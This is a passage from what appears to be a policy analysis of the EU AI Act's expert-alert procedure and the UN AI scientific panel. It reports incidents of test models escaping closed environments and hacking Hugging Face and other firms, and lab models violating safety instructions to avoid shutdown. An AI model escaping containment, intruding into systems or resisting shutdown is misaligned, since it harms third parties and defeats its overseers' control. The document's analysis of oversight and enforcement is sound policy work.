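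Christoph puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings for a fine, and can even keep a model off the market. But it may take such interim measures only if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears, at first sight, to have infringed the Act. A danger the Act's drafters did not foresee might not involve any infringement.

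An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk under Article 52. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of these models, but the public may not learn whether an alert led to a designation. Article 52 mentions alerts about a concrete risk but not alerts that a model meets the systemic-risk conditions. This omission probably makes little difference, since the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

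These measures all enforce the Act without changing it, which fits the panel's stated purpose. *Recital 151* describes the panel as support for implementing and enforcing the Act, in particular for the AI Office's monitoring of general-purpose models. An alert could still reveal that the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date, and Article 51 obliges the European Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. But the Commission would have to draw that conclusion itself, because the alert procedure has no step for considering whether the rule needs changing.

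### The company's right to an explanation

Companies have procedural rights at each of these stages. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the legal documentation site Springlex (2024), gives providers of general-purpose models the same rights that companies have under EU product law, which are set out in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for a decision against a company, inform the company of its legal remedies, and give it at least ten working days to respond before taking the decision. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

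Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The two-week deadline for an alert therefore applies only to the AI Office's decision on whether to pursue a case. Even if the Office decided on the first day to pursue the waterworks case, a recall could be many weeks away.

### Asking for a company's documents

The panel may need information from the developer before it can write a convincing alert. It cannot demand this information itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. A rapporteur must make the request with the approval of at least a third of the members, which is twenty out of sixty. The regulation on the panel requires the rapporteur to show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing its task, and that the request covers no more than is necessary for that task.

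The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with alerts, the two weeks start only when the request is complete. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission may send the company a request for information. If it doesn't, it must give the panel its reasons. The AI Office can also refuse the panel access later if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

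Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative face an extra obstacle, because only an appointed rapporteur can request the developer's documents, and the Commission's side appoints the rapporteur after consulting the chair. These members may also have trouble showing that the documents are necessary. An alert requires only a reason to suspect a danger, so the AI Office could reply that the panel can send one without the documents. The low standard of proof helps an expert who already has evidence, but it could make it harder for her to get more.

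Even if the company hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, can see them. At least 28 of the 31 members whose votes the alert needs would then have to rely on their colleagues' account. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it also prevents most of the panel from checking the most important evidence before voting.

The ICCL asked the Commission to add deadlines to these rules and to remove the references to trade secrets, since members are already bound by professional secrecy. The Commission added deadlines but kept the references to trade secrets.

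### What the panel and the public find out

If the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must explain its refusal to the panel, and it must regularly report such requests and its decisions to the AI Board. It has neither duty when it closes an alert. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers but doesn't have to, and under Article 19 of the regulation on the panel, the AI Office must close any alert on which it launches no measure. The AI Board has to be told of an alert only when a measure is coming. So the AI Office could close the waterworks alert on the tenth day, and neither the thirty-one experts who voted for it nor the governments on the AI Board would have a right to know why.

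The public may never learn that the panel has sent an alert, because alerts are not on the regulation's list of what the secretariat has to publish. The list includes the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to exceptions for confidential business information, trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests. The argument that an alert is a kind of opinion is weak, because the regulation treats alerts separately elsewhere. The Commission's page on the panel mentioned no alerts in November 2026, but the panel may still have sent some, since nobody has to publish them.

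The Future of Life Institute had proposed publishing both the alerts, without details that would identify the model or its provider, and a summary of what the AI Office decided. The final regulation includes neither proposal.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build products on someone else's model and believe that its provider has broken the Act. If a complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without imposing one. The panel has no equivalent right at any stage, though the comparison isn't exact, because an alert comes earlier and the Commission can also ignore a complaint at the start.

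### Is it right that the panel only advises?

There are good reasons to leave the final decision to the Commission. A recall could cut off thousands of businesses from a tool they use every day. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The sixty experts are private individuals whom voters cannot remove. They specialize in AI models and may have no special knowledge of how a recall would affect a hospital or a bank.

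The design is also fairer to developers, because the panel can raise an alert on suspicion and some suspicions will be wrong. If an alert automatically took a model off the market, the developer would need a chance to defend itself before the panel voted, and members would want much stronger evidence, so warnings would come later. Because an alert has no automatic consequences, experts can send one early. The Future of Life Institute used much the same reasoning to argue for a simple majority.

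Some secrecy is also necessary. A public alert about the waterworks might show attackers what to try before anyone had fixed the problem. The developer could also lose customers over a claim that later tests disproved. Removing the company's name wouldn't always help, because so few developers make the most powerful models that readers could often guess it.

However, none of this explains why the AI Office can close an alert without giving the panel a reason. The members have already signed declarations of confidentiality, and a short private explanation would reveal no more than the reasons the AI Office already gives them when it refuses a request for documents. It would also show the experts whether the AI Office had found their evidence weak, thought that the Act didn't cover the risk, or had nobody free to investigate. A lack of staff is a realistic possibility, since Christoph describes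 the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and cites a recommendation to increase the staff who supervise general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Learning that the Act didn't cover the risk would be especially useful, because it would point to a rule that might need changing.

Permanent secrecy is also harder to justify than temporary secrecy. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, the Commission could publish most of the alert and its own decision without helping attackers. Legislators could then see whether the AI Office was closing many alerts for the same reason. Under the current rules, they would have to rely on what the Commission chose to tell them.

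The AI Office has other kinds of influence over the panel. It helps to run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the rules of procedure. The Commission decides whose term to renew. There is no evidence that either has used these powers to discourage an alert, and members can begin one without asking permission. But a member who hopes for a second term might hesitate to criticise the office that the panel advises.

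Money could have a more immediate effect. Members are paid when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. Members who work on an alert of their own can expect the Commission to cover at most their travel and living expenses. Most members have university jobs, and persuading 31 people to support an alert may take weeks of testing and writing. This arrangement makes the panel more likely to study dangers the AI Office already has in mind than those the office has overlooked.

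Members who want a public answer could write an ordinary opinion instead. AAE (2024), a European association of actuaries, asked during the consultation whether the panel could issue opinions without the AI Office's review, which the draft left unclear. The final regulation allows members to start other tasks, as well as alerts, on their own initiative. It does not expressly require the AI Office to approve the resulting opinion, and the secretariat would have to publish it, apart from any confidential parts. The waterworks experts could therefore warn the public in general terms about models that can attack control systems. But the AI Office would have no deadline for responding to the opinion and would not have to make a decision, whereas a private alert requires one within two weeks. If the panel wanted both a public warning and a guaranteed decision, it would have to prepare both documents.

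## What a qualified alert can cover, tested on two cases

An alert has to name a model and its provider, which suits some dangers much better than others. If a model breaks into other people's computers, an alert can name that model and its owner. In the benefits ministries, officials lose their influence over five years to assistants from three companies, and none of the assistants malfunctions. The incidents of summer 2026 are close to what Article 90 seems designed for, while the ministries case is near its limit and perhaps beyond it.

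### Models that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At least one of the models was unreleased, and nobody had told them to leave the environment. Ten days later, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests.

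The European Commission was talking to both companies by then, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Its enforcement powers took effect two days later, on 2 August. The Commission first used them in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Another incident, in which OpenAI's models had targeted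 a German website, became public at about the time the requests went out.

The scientific panel held its special meeting on 9 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the subjects as the incidents, people's ability to monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Virkkunen told the members that the first requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models worldwide. One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Constantin also relays a Euronews report that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient before it sent formal requests.

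After the special meeting, the panel gave the AI Office questions to ask the two companies. On 18 November the AI Board reviewed recent AI incidents and heard from the panel's chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). At the panel's second regular meeting, on 23 November, the AI Office described its enforcement so far and the priorities for which it wanted scientific advice, according to the Commission.

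Unnamed people told Bloomberg that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (both accounts are in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Why an alert would have added little

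The Commission's accounts of the panel's work that autumn mention no qualified alert. The panel may still have sent one, since an alert can stay secret, but it had little reason to. The companies had announced the incidents themselves, and the AI Office was in contact with them before it had the power to fine them.

An alert would mainly have added a deadline. If the panel had submitted a complete alert on 3 August, the AI Office would have had to decide by 17 August whether to use its powers. It sent its first requests in the second half of that month, so the alert might have saved a week or two. By October, an alert would probably have saved no time, because the AI Office can meet its duty by choosing the mildest measure, a request for information, and it was already sending those.

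The panel did have influence through the questions it contributed. This informal route was quick and required no vote of 31 members, but it depended on the AI Office wanting help with a subject the office was already pursuing.

The incidents are also almost no evidence of how well the panel can detect a danger. Its members had been in office for only seven weeks when OpenAI made its disclosure, and a break-in at a well-known company is hard to miss. A danger that no company had announced would be a fairer test.

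### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Even in this apparently easy case, an alert about an unreleased model might fail because the model would not legally count as a general-purpose AI model. Article 90 applies to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate exemption covers "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market or in service.

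The exemption does not cover real-world testing. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The limit fits a company that decides to try out its product on the public. A developer whose model escapes made no such decision, and can argue that it was running the kind of laboratory test the Act exempts. A regulator can reply that the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the real world, whatever the developer had planned.

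The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Virkkunen maintains that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. Farrell, an analyst whose argument The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised before the incidents, also thinks the duties on cyber risks begin before release and even before training. But Farrell bases the AI Office's authority over Anthropic's model Mythos on a plan to deploy it in the EU. That condition could matter a great deal if a company trains one model to sell and another purely for research, and both escape. The lifecycle argument would be strong for the product, because the company had to assess its risks before selling it. It would be much weaker for the research model, which may be the more capable and dangerous of the two.

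According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed in October that the Act covers such research, and no court has ruled on the question. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. This is a good argument for what the law should do, but the definition of a general-purpose model makes it less certain that the law already does it.

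The panel could send an alert without settling the matter, but the AI Office could close it without publishing its legal view. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain publicly how it reads the exemption. He told MLex that deciding case by case does not provide enough legal certainty, and that if the exemption is that broad, "the AI Act would need to be updated". Lagodinsky suggested that the rule might need revision after reading about an accident, and he did not need an expert warning to do so.

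### Are the rules at fault, or their enforcement?

Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are sufficient. She told Reuters that lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring, and that the panel's recommendations would inform the regulators' work. Her argument has some merit, because a duty to assess risks can cover a danger that nobody had thought of when the duty became law. But this depends on companies looking for the danger and officials checking what they report.

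Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, considered the Commission's working methods unsuited to rapid change and its enforcement of the Act "not on the level" he would like. Other members of Parliament proposed adding rules on AI liability to fill gaps in the Act. In late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to strengthen regulation, given what it could cost if other countries did not follow.

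An open letter to EU leaders also put enforcement first. Three civil-society organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote it, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every available measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, such as those about evaluation results.

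Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a company to withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, understated the Act when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest weapon. He was more convincing when he added that a ban might achieve little if people could still get the model on the internet.

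The AI Office is also small for its task. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer from Virkkunen quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. McNeil reports that 38 more people were joining to monitor companies. More than 30 companies received information requests, so the safety unit had little more than one person for each set of replies. Many of its staff have a background in cybersecurity, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes another EU body's tests of two of the most capable models. The EU therefore has people who can understand a break-in, but nothing in these accounts suggests it has a comparable team that could study how a ministry makes its decisions.

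Most of the critics want the Commission to apply the existing rules more forcefully, which may delay any revision. Until the Commission finishes a case against either company, it can reasonably answer that nobody has shown the rules to be inadequate. A court judgment that testing is exempt would be much better evidence of a gap than any number of expert opinions.

### The ministries under Article 90

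Suppose all the benefits ministries are in EU member states, and a group of panel members has the figures on planted errors that would expose the problem. In the worse of the two ministries compared earlier, the assistant was wrong in 4 per cent of cases and officials caught one mistake in twenty.

The ministries buy assistants, which are AI systems built on general-purpose models, so an alert about a model would have to name the underlying one. If two of the three suppliers had built on the same model, the panel's case would be stronger, because that model would influence most of the decisions. If each supplier used a different model, the panel could prepare three alerts, each needing 31 votes. The Act does not forbid this, but it has no procedure for a danger that becomes serious only when all three models are counted together.

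*A named provider.* All three companies are known, so the members could give a contact for each. They would find it harder to explain what each company had done wrong, because the ministries set each official's caseload and let experienced staff leave.

The Union-level element is the easiest to meet. The same assistants work in several member states, and an update to one model could change who gets a disability payment in all of them on the same day.

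Whether the alert describes a *concrete identifiable risk* depends on which harm it covers. Wrong decisions are concrete, because the panel could state the number of people affected, the countries and the kind of benefit. If one model handled two million claims a year, 76,000 people would get a wrong decision that no official had caught.

The officials' loss of influence is a separate and much less concrete harm, with no date and no identifiable victims. It would remain even if the next version of the model made almost no mistakes. The 76,000 errors would vanish, and so would the basis for the alert, but the officials would still approve everything put in front of them, and in a few more years nobody in the ministry might be able to decide a claim unaided. An alert could therefore cover the errors that go uncaught because of disempowerment, but not the disempowerment itself.

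Gathering the evidence would be difficult too, because the panel's procedure for obtaining a provider's documents does not reach the ministries.

### Is it a systemic risk?

The phrase "concrete identifiable risk" omits the word "systemic", so the panel might argue that the risk in an alert need not meet the definition of systemic risk. But the heading of Article 90 refers to alerts of systemic risks, and a demand to reduce a risk depends on serious concern about a systemic one. An alert about a risk outside the definition might therefore be accepted but achieve little.

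The assistants easily meet one part of the definition, because a flaw in the model would spread to every ministry that used it. To show a significant impact on the EU market, the panel could point to harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Wrongly refusing a disability payment to tens of thousands of people would support that case, and the loss of a state's ability to run its own benefits system would support it more strongly. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists the protection of democracy and the rule of law among the Act's aims, which supports a broad reading of harm to society.

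It is harder to show that the risk is specific to the most capable models. Benefits decisions follow written rules, and a cheap model several generations old might handle most of them. Officials with six hundred cases a day would approve its proposals too, so weaker models might cause the same harm. The panel could reply that officials stopped checking only because the proposals were nearly always right, and that the proposals became that reliable only with the advanced models. Researchers could test this by giving officials proposals from an older model and seeing how soon they stopped checking.

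An alert might avoid this difficulty by relying on the other ground, that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can classify a model based on its reach as well as its capabilities, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A few dozen ministries are far fewer than that, though a model they use may have many other customers. Classification would require the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the provider of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold will usually have that duty already.

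### The Code of Practice and its risk lists

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
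- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The summer's incidents fit two of the four categories, loss of control and cyber offence. The ministries' case fits none of them. Each ministry can still switch its assistant off, so it has not lost control in the chapter's sense, and no assistant has manipulated the officials through persuasion or deception.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks of five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from the concentration of power. A provider could reasonably classify the ministries' problem as a risk to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. When enforcement began, the Commission said advanced providers must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four named risks, according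 to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The chapter also lists features that count towards treating a risk as systemic. Some, such as harm that is hard to reverse, favour the ministries' case, because a ministry whose experienced staff have left cannot rehire them in a month. But the case lacks another listed feature, high speed, because the process takes five years.

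The broader list is weak because it relies on the provider to identify the risks. A company must assess loss of control whether or not it thinks its model is dangerous, but it need not assess the decline of benefits offices unless it first concludes that its model could pose a systemic risk of this kind. The company earns money from that decline, and its engineers don't see how ministries work from the inside.

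### Could the panel defend an alert?

The panel members would make the best case for an alert by describing the situation on one day and leaving out the five-year story. A particular model proposes two million decisions a year in six member states, and officials there miss nineteen errors in twenty. The provider changed the model in March, and refusals rose in all six countries within a week. This description covers every element of Article 90, and the members need only have reason to suspect the risk. A harm that built up slowly can still leave a concrete and urgent weakness. The provider could also address it, for instance by warning ministries before each update or by testing the new version on old claims.

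The best argument against an alert is that the danger would remain even if the Commission took the model off the market. When a developer shuts down a model that has been attacking other companies, those attacks stop. But if one of the three benefits models disappeared, the ministries that used it would buy from the other two suppliers, and their officials would go on approving proposals by habit. This suggests that the danger comes from the way the ministries work, and that any sufficiently good model would create it. An alert would also single out one company for staffing decisions that governments made. The word "concrete" would lose much of its meaning if it covered every harmful habit people form around a popular product.

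The first argument is more convincing for the sudden effects of an update, and the second for the officials' loss of influence. The panel could probably defend an alert about the March change, but it would have great difficulty defending one to the effect that people no longer decide who receives benefits in Europe. This limitation is partly sensible, because the AI Office supervises model providers and has no authority over how many officials a ministry employs.

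### Routes that need no named model

Other parts of the Act fit the ministries better. The Act lists as high-risk the software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. Its human-oversight rules for such systems require that the people in charge of oversight be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Officials can be aware of this tendency and still have too many cases to check each output carefully.

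Public bodies will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they start using it, and update the assessment when relevant facts change. They must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the Act. The duty applies from 2 December 2027, and Uuk reports that the Commission invited comments on a draft template for the assessments until 15 January 2027. The template could include a question about how many planted errors officials catch. That question alone would produce the figures that an expert body needs. The panel is well placed to suggest it because it advises national authorities as well as the AI Office, though its suggestion would not bind the Commission. Once the Commission has adopted the template, ministries must use it. But each assessment would still describe only one ministry, and somebody would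 have to compare them to see that the same thing was happening everywhere.

The panel may also take up the problem through its own work. At the November meeting, its members discussed the scope of a project on harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks. Socio-technical risks are usually those that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, which fits the case of the ministries well. The European Commission has not published the project's scope, and research on persuasion could easily take up most of it, because experiments can measure persuasion and providers already have to assess it. Members can also propose subjects for future work and discuss them with the AI Office.

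Any opinion that came out of this work could have an effect through the Code of Practice. When signatories list possible systemic risks, they have to take into account relevant information that the panel sends them or publishes. If the panel reported that officials in six countries had stopped checking the assistants' proposals, the three providers, assuming they had signed the Code, would have to consider whether their models posed such a risk. They could conclude that the models did not, but they would have to address the question in a process that the AI Office supervises. That may achieve more than an alert that the Office closes without comment.

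The expert text closest to the ministries' problem came from outside the panel. On 16 November 2026 the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which advises the Commission on science, and the European Group on Ethics issued the joint statement *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It opens with a warning, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's text, that "new forms of societal and strategic dependency come into being" as AI becomes part of government, essential public services and everyday life. This covers the ministry that can no longer decide a claim unaided, and the advisers could write it without accusing any company or identifying a faulty model.

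The advisers recommend stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while lower-risk uses may move faster. Reversibility is a useful criterion here because a ministry would have to ask, before letting its experienced staff go, whether it could take the work back. Article 90 does not provide for that question. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. In the ministries, someone other than the three suppliers would then measure how often the assistants were wrong.

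The statement also goes further than any alert could by addressing the law itself. It advises against weakening existing legislation and recommends that regulation evolve in step with the technology. An alert about the March update could lead to a demand that one provider test its models more carefully, while the statement could lead the Commission to propose a new rule for every ministry. Legally, though, the statement is only advice, and the AI Act sets no date by which the Commission must respond to its own chief scientists and ethicists.

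## The UN scientific panel and the periodic assessment

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. The panel doesn't have to accuse a company or name a model in its assessments, so it can describe slow changes that a qualified alert could hardly cover. For example, it could report that ministries in forty countries rely on the same three suppliers, without showing that any supplier had done something wrong. But no reader is required to act on the panel's findings, and there is no deadline for a response.

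### What the General Assembly set up

The UN General Assembly's Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their task is to analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution gives them no power to test a model or demand a company's records. For example, if nobody has measured how often benefits officials miss planted errors, the panel can only point out the gap.

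The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the members could write that overworked officials approve decisions without checking them, but they would overstep if they told parliaments to limit those officials' caseload.

A year is a long time to wait for a warning about AI, so it matters whether the panel can publish between annual reports. The resolution provides for an annual report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary", and these briefs could just be chapters of the report. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) instead interprets the wording as permission to publish briefs in addition to the annual report, as pressing issues arise. On that reading, a brief is the closest thing the panel has to an alert, though no one would be required to respond to it.

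The panel is not allowed to deal with military AI. Its members can study how AI could replace the clerks in a welfare office, but not how it could replace soldiers.

The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends forty to the General Assembly, which appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, and keep doing so once appointed. Unlike the EU's rules, the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds. Company scientists know things about the most capable models that few professors do, but their presence also makes it easier for a government to dismiss a finding it dislikes.

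The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others with an interest in AI meet for up to two days a year, hear the panel present its report, and discuss it. Two co-chairs then write a summary. In 2027, when the Dialogue moves to New York, the co-chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

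That review, scheduled for the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, may also decide whether the panel continues. The members' terms run until February 2029, so a panel that displeased enough governments could lose its mandate before those terms end.

### From proposal to vote

The idea came from the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which, according to Minkara, spent nearly a year looking for gaps in global discussions of AI. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the advisory body recommended a scientific panel that would publish an annual report and quarterly research digests. It also recommended ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks and serious gaps in governance, which would have given the panel an explicit warning function. The resolution mentions only thematic briefs and doesn't connect them to new risks.

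The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States, one of the two opponents, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and said that AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate.

The objection is hard to defend as a description of the panel, which can't dictate anything and isn't even allowed to recommend a policy. It has more force against what could follow, because governments that agree on common understandings in 2027 may later treat them as expectations, and the panel's findings will have shaped those understandings. Despite the vote, two of the panel's forty members are from the United States, the maximum for any country.

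Supporters mostly argued that governments lacked a common set of facts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would give them independent and impartial assessments from experts around the world. The panel says other expert groups are valuable, but each covers only certain regions or sectors, or lacks continuity. This is a good reason for a country without its own AI researchers to vote for the panel. The panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

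### Dependence, concentration and control

The members produced their preliminary report in less than five months. They never use the term "gradual disempowerment", but they cover much of what it describes.

The panel's evidence on concentration is its most solid because much of it consists of counts. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models, so decisions about safeguards and release largely rest with them. The panel calls the concentration of power one of several "foundational threats to democratic society". That conclusion may be right, but the counts alone don't establish it, because a few companies can own most of a country's computers while its voters still decide what the companies may do with them.

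The panel is mainly concerned with dependence among countries. A state that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. The benefits ministries are in this position. The panel also discusses individuals who become dependent on AI companions, but says much less about institutions that lose the ability to do their own work.

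It does describe an experiment showing how such a loss can stay hidden. In Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the ordinary chatbot's users underperformed, while the tutoring version reduced this harm. A ministry could similarly miss a loss among its officials if it judged them only by the work they produced with the assistant.

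The panel's strongest warnings concern loss of control. It finds that the risk grows significantly as AI agents get more freedom to act, and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Some of its evidence came from laboratories, where models had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Three weeks after publication, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The panel had warned of this kind of danger before the disclosure, though it could not have known about the incident.

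The panel's passage on oversight is the most useful one for rules that require human approval. The panel writes that a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes". It would rather assign people to uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that no machine can check yet. It also finds that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement and lacks clear expectations about when people should step in and whether they can reverse a decision. This describes the office manager with forty agents very well. The passage gives legislators good reason to doubt a law that measures oversight only by the number of approvals.

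The panel also thinks evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its users and surroundings, not just the model identified in a qualified alert.

### What the panel doesn't know

The panel lists seven subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on individuals and society. It says the path from conversations with AI to outcomes such as weaker civic participation is poorly understood. Existing studies capture snapshots, "but not the cumulative trajectory".

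The loss of influence is gradual and cumulative, so the panel has mostly reported that nobody has the evidence to assess it. That finding may still be useful. The panel says that economic and social effects will stay hard to measure unless governments update their national statistics and get more data from AI developers. A statistical office could start on this without waiting for a new law.

When studies conflict, the panel reports the differing results. For example, it notes that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, and that Danish data show almost no effect. Its economic forecasts range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario of full automation. In that scenario output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60 per cent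 towards zero. This would be an extreme case of economic disempowerment, but the panel doesn't say how likely it is.

The members affirm a "broad consensus", but none has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell, for example, whether two or fifteen of the forty had doubts about the passage on loss of control.

The panel doesn't grade its confidence either. It writes, for instance, that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A minister could take this to mean a chance of 1 per cent or 50 per cent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns probabilities to such words. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. If a parliament bound itself to respond to certain findings of the AI panel,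 it would need a similar scale to know which findings required a response.

### Does the panel ask anything of lawmakers?

The UN panel's preliminary report comes close to prescribing policy in places, though it contains no list of recommendations and doesn't tell any legislature to amend a particular law by a particular date. The panel calls agentic AI a change that "demands action" because institutions built to oversee static models do not fit systems that act in the real world. It says that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to account for who controlled an agent and who is responsible for what it did. It also says companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

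These passages amount to a finding that some rules are out of date, which an expert warning must provide for the five-step argument. But the panel also writes, "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them." Officials could quote that sentence to defend the current law or the passage on agents to argue for changing it. The panel could have avoided this by saying which instruments still work for agents. Its planned brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness would be a good place to ask whether human approval still works. Its other planned subjects, which include child safety, the environment and financial markets, are less closely related to the problem.

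People speaking for themselves were blunter than the report. In the UN's announcement of it (United Nations, 2026), co-chair Maria Ressa said humanity would fail to realise AI's gains if the world stayed on its present course, and Guterres urged leaders to act together without delay. This division of labour is sensible because the Secretary-General may ask for action and the panel may not, but it has a drawback if governments stop distinguishing between the findings and the appeals.

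### Geneva and afterwards

The UN published the report, which runs to nearly sixty pages, on 1 July 2026. It was scheduled for presentation at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which gave governments five days to read it before the discussion. More than thirty members planned to attend. The Dialogue has no power to adopt rules, so even a favorable reception there could not have changed one.

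No law or government decision appears to rest on the report so far. Five months is too short for most legislation, and the report is preliminary, with the first comprehensive one due in 2027. Influence can also be hard to trace, since an official may use a finding without citing it. An early opportunity to cite the report came on 21 September, when leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission jointly appealed for control of the most advanced models. They referred to recent incidents in which AI systems had got round safeguards and entered real-world systems, and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives", but did not mention the panel. The summer's incidents seem to have influenced them more than the assessment did, although its warnings may have helped them see the incidents as part of a pattern.

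### The AI Safety Report and the IPCC

The panel's closest counterpart is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the report. More than a hundred experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The IPCC, founded in 1988, is the usual model for proposals of this kind.

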